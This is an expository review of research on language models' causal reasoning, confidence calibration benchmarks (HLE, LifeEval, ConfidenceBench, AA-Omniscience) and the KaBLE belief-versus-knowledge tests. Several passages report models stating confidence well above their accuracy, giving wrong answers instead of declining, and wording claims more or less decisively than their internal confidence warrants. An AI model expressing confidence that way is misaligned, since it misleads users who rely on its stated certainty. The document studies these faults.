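For causal reasoning, the relevant theorem is that observational data alone cannot always determine the effect of an intervention. For example, in one system $X$ is a fair coin toss and $Y$ copies it 90% of the time, while in another $Y$ is the coin toss and $X$ copies it 90% of the time. In both systems, an observer sees two 1s in 45% of cases, two 0s in 45%, and different values in 10%. If someone sets $X$ to 1, however, $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.9 in the first system and 0.5 in the second. An observer who doesn't know which system they are watching cannot work out which probability to expect, however many cases they see.

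In their causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a lower level of Pearl's ladder almost never determines a higher one. They call the exceptions collapses. In a collapse, all causal models that agree on, say, the associations also agree on the effects of every intervention. The models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero among all causal models, which means that such models can exist but a model chosen at random has probability zero of being one. Likewise, experiments almost never determine all counterfactuals. The theorem applies to data without assumptions. With outside knowledge of which variables can affect which, researchers can often compute the effect of an intervention from observations, for example by adjusting for a known confounder.

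Chang (2026) argues in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that next-token training gives a language model no signal to distinguish an association from the effect of an intervention. In Chang's example, packages on red shelves fall with probability 0.7 because the red shelves stand near a busy loading dock, but a package that someone moves to a red shelf far from the dock falls with probability 0.1. According to Chang, the model learns the first probability and will use it to answer a question about the second, an error Chang calls rung collapse. Training on outcomes doesn't necessarily help, because a model that reaches the right answer from a wrong causal picture earns the same reward, and the training may reinforce its mistake.

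Training text differs from a table of packages and shelves because people write about experiments and say which numbers came from them. In the example of the 200 patients whose doctors mostly treated the severe cases, one article might report that 58% of the patients whom doctors chose to treat recovered. Another might report that 70% of treated patients recovered in a randomised trial. To predict the number in both articles, a model must give 58 in one context and 70 in the other, and confusing them raises its loss. For these sentences, ordinary next-token training does separate $P(y \mid x)$ from $P(y \mid do(x))$. The text as a whole is observational data about what people write, but what they write includes the results of interventions.

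Chang's formal proposition allows for this. It rules out only that a model can reliably compute the effects of interventions for causal structures "not explicitly represented" in its training text. This claim is much weaker than the claim that next-token training cannot distinguish the two quantities, and much easier to defend. Matej Zečević and colleagues (2023) had already suggested in *Causal Parrots* that language models answer causal questions well when their training text contains correlations between causal facts, which the models can learn like anything else. How models handle a system that nobody has written about remains an open question.

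If a model has only observations of a system, the causal hierarchy theorem applies to it in full, as it would to a statistician with the same data. Neither can recover the effect of an intervention without assumptions, so failure on that task would not show a weakness specific to language models. A scientist in this position would run an experiment, and it is possible to learn how to do that from text or other records.

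In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether passive training can teach a model to find causes by experimenting. They trained agents only to imitate records of an expert that first experimented to find out what caused what, then used the result to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves at test time, they experimented and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. Language models trained only to predict the next word also generalised such strategies from a few examples in the prompt, if the examples came with explanations. So data collected by someone else can teach a method for finding causes, even where it can't supply the answer for a new system. The experiments were limited to small, artificial environments with clear variables, and the result depends on the model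 being able to intervene at test time.

Language models with access to tools can now often intervene on a system. Chang proves that an action counts as an intervention if only the agent's command determines it and the variable's usual causes have no influence. Database writes, running code and calls to other programs can all qualify. A model that edits one line of a program and runs it again is on the second level of Pearl's ladder of causation. Chang's argument is therefore strongest against a model that answers from text alone about an unfamiliar system. In Chang's tests on text scenarios designed to provoke rung collapse, the reported rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 3.7%. This low rate is consistent with the proposition, which concerns what training can't guarantee and doesn't predict how often a model will go wrong. The training text also probably includes many questions about familiar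 kinds of confounding.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which makes near-optimal decisions under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model is.

The proof shows that such an agent's choices reveal its causal knowledge. In a simplified version, the agent is told that someone has set $X$ to 1 and is offered, at varying prices, a bet that pays one dollar if $Y=1$. An optimal agent accepts at any price below 90 cents in the first of the two coin systems above, and only below 50 cents in the second. The price in dollars at which it stops accepting is $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$. Richens and Everitt vary a mixture of interventions instead of a price, and they reconstruct the causal graph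 and its probabilities from the points at which the best decision changes.

This result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because good decisions under many interventions carry information that observations lack. Its relevance to language models depends on its assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows what has changed, that the agent's decision affects its own payoff without altering the environment's other variables and, most importantly, that the agent is robust. If a language model made good decisions under every relevant change, we could conclude that it had something equivalent to a causal model. If it performs well only on the kinds of change that its training text describes, it may need only a partial causal model. A high score on a benchmark of familiar cases can't distinguish a model that is fully robust from one that performs well only on those cases.

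## Tests that ask a model how likely it is to be right, or let it decline to answer

Open mathematical problems are a good way to test a model's confidence on unfamiliar cases, because the model cannot have read the answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with differential equations. Half were to be obscure and half somewhat better known, and the model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one. It made its forecasts on August 12. Copies of the model then worked on all 100 problems until September 1, using web search, numerical computation and other copies as reviewers. Every accepted solution has a proof in Lean, though some proofs assume standard geometric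 facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

The results exclude thirteen problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two that it had found itself while compiling the list. Three were not clear true-or-false questions. For two others, the model's answer relied on a condition missing from the researchers' wording. On the remaining 87, the model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of success and solved 9 (10.3%).

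| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model was overconfident in every band, so ECE equals the difference between its average confidence and its average accuracy, 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, and a forecast of 50% on every problem would have scored 0.25. Splitting the Brier score by these bands gives roughly 0.267 for miscalibration, 0.010 for resolution and 0.093 for uncertainty. The uncertainty term is the score that a forecast of 10.3% on every problem would have received.

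The forecasts still seem to carry some information about which problems the model would solve. AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem usually had a higher forecast than an unsolved one. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70.

The evidence for this ranking ability is weak, however. Two of the nine solved problems share one argument and three share another, so there are only about six separate successes. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the problems in linked groups, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance level of 0.5. They also don't report how much effort went into each problem, and more work on the promising ones could have produced part of the ranking. The overconfidence is much too large to be explained by these weaknesses.

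The model often mistook a plausible reduction for a proof. It gave itself an 85% chance of success on a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid, but got no further than reducing the problem to the signs of two explicit quantities. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the success rate is probably out of date. The gap between confidence and success may be too, depending on how the newer models' confidence has changed along with their ability.

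### Confidence changes less than difficulty does

The gap between confidence and accuracy is much smaller on more ordinary questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct.

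That nine-point average combines errors in opposite directions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. On science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, they did very well and were underconfident, apart from the smallest model. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported it in people in 1977.

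The simplest explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Suppose a model gets 90% right on an easy test and 50% right on a hard one, while its average confidence falls only from 80% to 60%. It will be underconfident by ten points on the easy test and overconfident by ten on the hard one. Almost any model with this pattern will look overconfident on a test with enough hard questions.

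A law exam and a science quiz differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which difficulty is the only thing that varies. They give the model a person's sex and minimum age, and ask it to guess the age at death. The model also states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess $k$ and a margin of $r$ years it is

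$$P(\text{within } r \text{ years of } k)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of age $i$ dies at that age. Take a man of 80, with illustrative death rates of 6% at 80, 7% at 81 and 8% at 82. A guess of 81 with a margin of one year is right with probability

$$0.06+0.94\times0.07+0.94\times0.93\times0.08\approx0.196$$

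A model that states 50% here is therefore overconfident by 30 points, and the researchers can measure this error without waiting for any deaths.

With a one-year margin, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability of being right was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% on average, and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Most of this insensitivity came from the six chat models. The other five were reasoning models, which their developers trained to work through problems at length before answering.

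| LifeEval averages | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that the guess is right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |

A value of 1 in the bottom row would mean that difficulty has no effect on stated confidence. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996, with an average confidence of 79.8%. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, and the best possible guesses would have been right only 56.8% of the time. LifeEval therefore separates calibration from accuracy unusually well.

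It mostly tests aleatoric uncertainty, though, so a model needs to know a distribution rather than notice which of its own beliefs are wrong. The life tables are also public, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen them in training. Noticing its own errors may be harder for a model to learn. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy. On questions far from the training data, the learned confidence followed how consistent a model's answers were rather than whether they were right, so it doesn't help detect an error the model makes every time.

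### Why the best Brier score may not mean the best confidence

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 commercial models on 200 questions written for the benchmark. For each question, the model chooses one of four options and states the probability that its choice is right. The questions are private so that the answers can't enter training data. Fifty questions each cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that should be impossible to know from a distance, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% gets a Brier score of $0.25\times0.75=0.1875$.

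Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The difference between 0.103 and 0.105 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model, so the volunteer and the top two models were effectively equal.

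They are equal for different reasons, as we can see by comparing them with $a(1-a)$, the score each would have got by stating its average accuracy $a$ on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from stating average accuracy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
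| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

By this measure the volunteer's confidence was the most informative, and much of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score came from knowing more answers. The volunteer also had the lowest ECE, 0.053, compared with 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. These results are weak evidence about people in general, because they come from one person, and someone who can search the web usually knows whether the search succeeded.

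The stronger models mostly stated 25% confidence on the supposedly unknowable questions, as they should when guessing, but they chose the right option far more than a quarter of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count this as underconfidence. It also suggests that the questions are not entirely unknowable, perhaps because a kiosk is more likely to be some colours than others.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

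The longest public record of stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that appeared in early 2025. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, ask each model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. They report a root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which uses the same confidence bands as ECE but squares the gaps before averaging:

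$$\text{RMS error}=\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Large gaps count for more, so the result is never below ECE when both use the same bands. The early models' errors were 89% for GPT-4o, 88% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% for OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, so its typical stated confidence must have been around 90%.

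On Scale Labs' current *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the most accurate entry has a calibration error of 39%, and the entry just below it has 20%, the lowest on the board. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the scores of several named models as of May 2026. Part of the apparent progress in calibration is automatic, because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident, even if its stated confidence stays the same.

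A hypothetical model that states 92% confidence on every question shows how much of the error follows automatically from low accuracy. At GPT-4o's accuracy, its error would be about 89%, the same as GPT-4o's. The right-hand column below gives the hypothetical model's error at each of the other accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if it always stated 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
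| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 46% |
| Lowest error on the board | 46.5% | 20% | 46% |
| Highest accuracy on the board | 54.8% | 39% | 37% |

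Answering more questions correctly could explain the most accurate entry's entire fall from 89% to 39%. The same is true of Google's Gemini models, Meta's Muse Spark and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 do better than the imaginary model, so their confidence must reflect their limits at least somewhat. The confidence of the entry with an error of 20% reflects its limits far more than theirs does.

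Progress has also been uneven. In August 2025, one entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* already had a calibration error of 34%, with an accuracy of only 20.3%. This is lower than the error of today's most accurate entry, and the imaginary model would have had an error of 72% at the same accuracy. Scale Labs lists no calibration error for some of the newest models, including Sonnet 5.5, although it does list that model's accuracy.

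Mistakes in the answer key add a little to all these errors, because a confident, correct answer can be marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Those subjects make up 18% of the exam, so such mistakes would affect about 5% of all questions, which is too few to account for errors of 40 or 50%. The organisers have started a continually revised version of the exam.

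### Whether question selection creates the overconfidence

A more serious objection to Humanity's Last Exam is how the organisers selected its questions. They tried each submission on several leading models and advanced it only if the models failed it or, on multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing.

Such a filter can make even a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If an examiner keeps only the 200 it missed, the model will have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on the exam, a calibration error of 80 percentage points. The error arises because the examiner selected questions using information the model didn't have, which was which answers were wrong.

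The published numbers give a rough estimate of how much of the early overconfidence this selection could explain. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed the filter. A model that failed all of those was right at most about 81% of the time, so if it was calibrated over all the attempts, its average confidence was at most 81%. Its average confidence on the questions it failed would have been no higher, because a calibrated model fails more often where its confidence is low. The early calibration errors of 83 to 89% are just above that limit, so selection could account for most of the overconfidence, though probably not quite all of it. This assumes that the expert reviewers, who cut the 13,000 down to 2,500, didn't favour questions on which the models were most confident.

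The filtering also affects models released after it, because models tend to make similar mistakes. If a new model is also calibrated at 80%, and 120 of its 200 mistakes are among the 200 questions the examiner kept, it will get 40% right on the exam while stating 80% confidence. The error on *Humanity's Last Exam* is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a model's confidence in everyday use. Claude Opus 4.6 had an RMS error of 46% on that exam, but an ECE of 0.069 on *ConfidenceBench*. The difference between the two formulas is far too small to explain that gap. Comparisons between models on the exam are more reliable, since all the models answer the same questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 have almost the same accuracy on it, but their errors are 50% and 67% respectively.

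The conjecture study selected its problems differently. Before anyone knew the outcomes, it kept those with forecasts of 50% or more. This can't make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident, because 60% of the problems it rates at 60% should work out regardless of which others were discarded. But it can magnify the mistakes of a forecaster with noisy estimates. A model that searches many open problems for promising ones will tend to pick those whose chances it has overestimated, just as the winner of an auction tends to be a bidder who overvalued the item.

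The request for exactly 100 problems may have contributed as well. If the model could find only 30 that it really gave an even chance of solving, it had to fill the list with others and label them at least 50%. Nearly half of the 87 forecasts are in the lowest band, but leaving them out barely reduces the overconfidence. On the other 45 problems, the model's stated confidence averaged about 70%, and it solved 7 (16%).

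So the objection is strong against the headline numbers of Humanity's Last Exam and much weaker against the conjecture study, although 100 problems chosen by a mathematician might have given a smaller gap. Neither kind of selection affects LifeEval, whose questions come from combinations of age, sex and margin, yet the chat models were still clearly overconfident on its hard questions.

### What happens when a model may decline

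Users often need a model to say that it doesn't know, more than they need a percentage. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software, and lets the model decline. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and declining costs nothing, on a scale from −100 to 100. The company also reports a hallucination rate:

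$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

It thus measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest listed rates, both at 4%.

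The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so this comparison doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is badly calibrated. Fable 5.2 answered about 91 of every 100 questions, and around 87% of those answers were correct. A model that was exactly 87% sure of each of those 91 answers, and declined the other nine, would be perfectly calibrated and have the same hallucination rate of 57%. It would also be following the best strategy for the net score, since answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%.

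The Gemini 4 models answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, 67, 65 and 64, so no Gemini 4 model can score much above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, their accuracy is therefore at most about 66%. A Gemini 4 model with 60% accuracy would get 1.6% of the questions wrong, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With the usual penalty of one point, the hypothetical Gemini model scores about 58 and Fable 5.2 scores 67. With a penalty of three points, which suits a user who wants answers only above 75% confidence, the Gemini model scores $60-3\times1.6\approx55$ and Fable 5.2 scores $79-3\times12=43$. Fable 5.2 scores higher only when the penalty is below about 1.8 points. It might decline more often, however, if it were told about the higher penalty.

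A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, though its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Artificial Analysis (2026) therefore counts accuracy and the avoidance of hallucination separately in its overall ranking of models, at 10% and 5% of the total. A lucky guess still raises accuracy, which has twice the weight.

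Version 1.1 of the test also removed questions that nearly every model could answer, which lowered most models' scores. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared directly.

### Model size and reasoning effort

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model of each generation got a better Brier score than its smaller siblings, and concluded that scale helps calibration. Their ECE figures make this less convincing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 against 0.183) but a worse ECE (0.141 against 0.110). Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Brier score with no advantage in ECE. In both pairs the larger model was more accurate, which improves the Brier score by itself. On LifeEval, where the models' accuracy varies little, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.185, and the version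 with 8 billion had 0.142. Larger models know more, but these results don't show that size alone makes them better judges of what they know.

GPT-5 on *ConfidenceBench* gives the cleanest comparison of reasoning effort, because the network is the same at each setting. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Its ECE was 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076, and these differences are well within the variation between runs. Some extra reasoning therefore seems to help, partly because the model gets more answers right, but the benefit levels off by the standard setting. More effort had no clear effect on how readily Fable 5.2 declined to answer. Between its high and maximum effort settings on AA-Omniscience, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, while the hallucination rate implied by its scores stayed a little under 60%.

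Training a model to reason may matter more for calibration than how long it reasons on a given question. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 and its chat model V3 from the same base model. On LifeEval, R1 had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for V3. Since the two models share a network design and size, the difference must come from post-training or from the longer reasoning that post-training makes possible.

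*AbstentionBench*, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, tests models on many kinds of unanswerable question. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues' summary, it found that training for reasoning can make models worse at abstaining and lead them to state falsehoods confidently. This is compatible with R1's result on LifeEval, where every question has a correct probability that a model can work out by reasoning. Training that rewards only right answers doesn't encourage a model to decline when a question has no answer.

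## Tests of telling belief from knowledge and of wording certainty accurately

People usually express certainty with phrases like "I know", "I believe" or "I vaguely remember" rather than percentages, and listeners draw conclusions from the verb. Linguists call verbs like "know" factive because "Maya knows that the shop is open" can be true only if the shop is open. "Maya believes that the shop is open" can be true even if the shop is shut. To interpret such sentences correctly, a model has to distinguish whether the claim is true from whether the person believes it.

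### What KaBLE asks and how models scored

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation, to test whether models can tell belief from knowledge. The team's study of 24 models appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Dolan's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (2025), the researchers began with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, half true and half altered to be false. They put each sentence into 13 question templates, producing 13,000 questions.

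In one item the user says, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", and then asks whether they believe it. The model can choose yes, no or undeterminable. Suzgun and colleagues count only "yes" as correct, because the user has just stated the belief. A model that answers "no" because knuckle-cracking doesn't cause arthritis gets the item wrong.

GPT-4o confirmed that a person held a stated belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Choosing among the three options at random would give 33%, so R1's errors were systematic. A model that always answered whether the belief was true, instead of whether the person held it, would score 100% on true beliefs and 0% on false ones, and R1 came close to that pattern. Recent models usually identify false claims correctly. Nature Asia's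 *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that on plain questions of fact, models released since GPT-4o averaged 91.1% on true statements and 91.5% on false ones.

The models did much better when the belief belonged to somebody else. The newer ones correctly confirmed 95% of false beliefs held by "James" or "Mary", compared with 62.6% of the user's own ("I believe"). Most of the improvement from older to newer models was also on other people's beliefs. The loss of accuracy on false beliefs shrank from 15.5% to 1.6% for a third person, but only from 38.6% to 34.3% for the user. Because "James believes it" and "I believe it" have the same logic, a model with no grasp of false belief should fail on both.

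KaBLE provides less evidence about knowledge than about belief. When a user claims to know something false, the scoring rules don't treat any answer as definitely right, because a model could reasonably rely on either the user's word or its own information. Dolan reports that models rarely pointed out that a falsehood can't be known. Models were more accurate on true claims introduced by "I know" (92.1%) than on true claims without such a cue (85.7%). Suzgun and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on surface wording, but a listener who understood that knowledge implies truth would also be more likely to accept a claim introduced by "I know".

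### Misunderstanding belief, or answering a different question

It is odd to say that you believe something and then ask whether you do. Outside a test, a person who asks this probably wants to know whether they are right, and a correction would help them. James Zou, the study's senior author, told Dolan that the failures suggest models lack "a good mental model of the users". He gave the example of a tutor that has to acknowledge what a student is confused about before it can help. A good tutor would also correct the mistake. KaBLE's format lets a model do both by writing that the claim is false and then choosing "yes".

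In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models KaBLE's belief question in 18 versions, replacing "believe" with expressions such as "suppose", "was told" and "am 80% confident". The correct answer was always "yes". For each expression, they subtracted accuracy on false claims from accuracy on true ones.

| Expression | Gap, in percentage points |
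|---|---|
| I vaguely remember | 50 |
| I am certain | 49 |
| I believe | 28 |
| I seriously doubt | −14 |

The reversal in the bottom row is consistent with the models judging whether the user is right. A user who doubts a claim is right only if the claim is false, so a model making that judgment would say "yes" more often for false claims, as the models did. The top row is harder to interpret because "remember that" is normally factive too. Arguably, nobody remembers an event that never happened, so some of the "errors" there may be defensible readings of the verb.

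The user's stated certainty also mattered, but only at 100%. In the five largest models, accuracy stayed at 73% or higher, and usually above 90%, when the user claimed 0% to 80% confidence. At 100%, accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims and hardly changed on true ones.

The models' written reasoning often shows where they go wrong. Gemma 3 12B, for example, received a false statement about the First Crusade that began "I suppose that". Its answer began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It then corrected the name of the pope and the religion of Jerusalem's rulers, and chose "no". The model misread the question, rather than understanding it and deciding that a correction would be kinder. Another model sorted 9,000 passages of such reasoning by their main strategy and labelled 42.9% as fact-checking. On false claims, the fact-checking passages led to the right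 answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

That difference doesn't prove that fact-checking causes the errors, since some claims may make both more likely. Nguyen and Salim therefore tested adding one sentence to the prompt. Telling the models that their job was not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. A sentence that allowed either also raised accuracy, to 56.8%. All three sentences mention "the user's stated belief", so part of the gain probably comes from making the question clearer.

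| Model, with "I believe" | True claims | False claims | False claims, fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt changes neither a model's design nor its weights, so a model that goes from 33% to 96% already had the ability to answer correctly. Size seems to help, but it can't be the whole explanation. Among models with 27 billion parameters, the gap between true and false claims is 3 points for Gemma 3 and 14 for Qwen 3.5, although Qwen is newer. The most likely cause is habits learned in training, but nobody has yet confirmed this by testing the same model on KaBLE before and after each stage of its training.

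In all of these tests, including those on James and Mary, the right answer is always "yes", so a program that always printed "yes" would get a perfect score. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions in the list of options and found similar gaps, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word. An instruction that only made the models more agreeable would therefore appear to improve their understanding. Questions such as "I believe it. Do I not believe it?" would distinguish agreeableness from understanding, but Nguyen and Salim leave those for future work.

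Another experiment, which did check for agreeableness, reduced attention from the answer tokens to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When the question was whether the claim was true, accuracy on false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model hadn't just started saying yes to everything. In the other nine models, though, the effects were small or absent, and one got worse.

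Other evidence suggests that models treat belief as weaker than fact. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 open models accepted false claims worded in 19 styles. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the least persuasive styles, while commands to remember the claim and appeals to an authority were among the most persuasive. A model that took every reported belief as fact would not show this difference. Instruction-tuned models, which have had a form of post-training, also accepted the false claims less than their base versions did. This fits the idea that post-training makes models readier to correct users, although accepting a false claim and confirming that someone holds it are different tasks.

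KaBLE documents a real fault in how models respond to users, but it is weak evidence that they can't tell belief from fact. The evidence also comes from older systems. The newest models that Suzgun and colleagues highlight, including R1, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from late 2024 and early 2025. Nguyen and Salim's ten models include the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family but no closed frontier model. Neither study covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so we don't know whether the fault persists in the leading models of late 2026.

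### Comparing a model's wording with its own uncertainty

If a model writes "this is definitely the case", a reader will assume that it has high confidence in the claim. Researchers call wording faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. If a model has high internal confidence in a wrong answer and states it with certainty, its wording is faithful but its confidence is badly calibrated.

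Measuring this requires turning both wording and internal confidence into numbers. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score how decisive each step of a model's reasoning sounds, from 0 to 1. Gemini's instructions included examples based on studies of how people interpret hedges. On short texts, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.884.

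For internal confidence they used three estimates. One comes from the probabilities of the tokens the model considered at each point. Another combines token probabilities with the network's internal activations and carries over confidence from earlier steps. The third is based on sampling: the model restarts from the same point ten times, and confidence is the share of continuations consistent with the original step. With $D$ for decisiveness and $C$ for internal confidence, the faithfulness of a step is

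$$F=1-|D-C|$$

If a step worded with "probably" scores 0.7 for decisiveness and nine of ten continuations agree with it, its faithfulness is $1-|0.7-0.9|=0.8$. The researchers average this score over the steps of a response, then over responses across the range of confidence that the model uses.

They applied the method to seven open models and five sets of problems in mathematics, science, law and other fields. The decisiveness of the models' wording changed much less than their accuracy did. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was right on 62.8% of olympiad problems and 6.3% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but its average decisiveness fell only from 0.834 to 0.680. When models state their confidence as a percentage, it also falls less than their accuracy on hard questions.

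The clearest result is about training for reasoning. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long reasoning texts generated by R1. The figures below are for graduate-level questions, and internal confidence comes from the estimate that carries over earlier steps.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
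| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

The reasoning versions sounded far more hesitant, yet their internal confidence rose slightly. They had learned from texts full of second thoughts and self-correction, and may have picked up the hesitant style without becoming less confident. Training can also have the opposite effect. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on R1's reasoning sounded more decisive than the standard Qwen3-8B but had lower token confidence. Its faithfulness on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.785, compared with 0.546 for the standard model.

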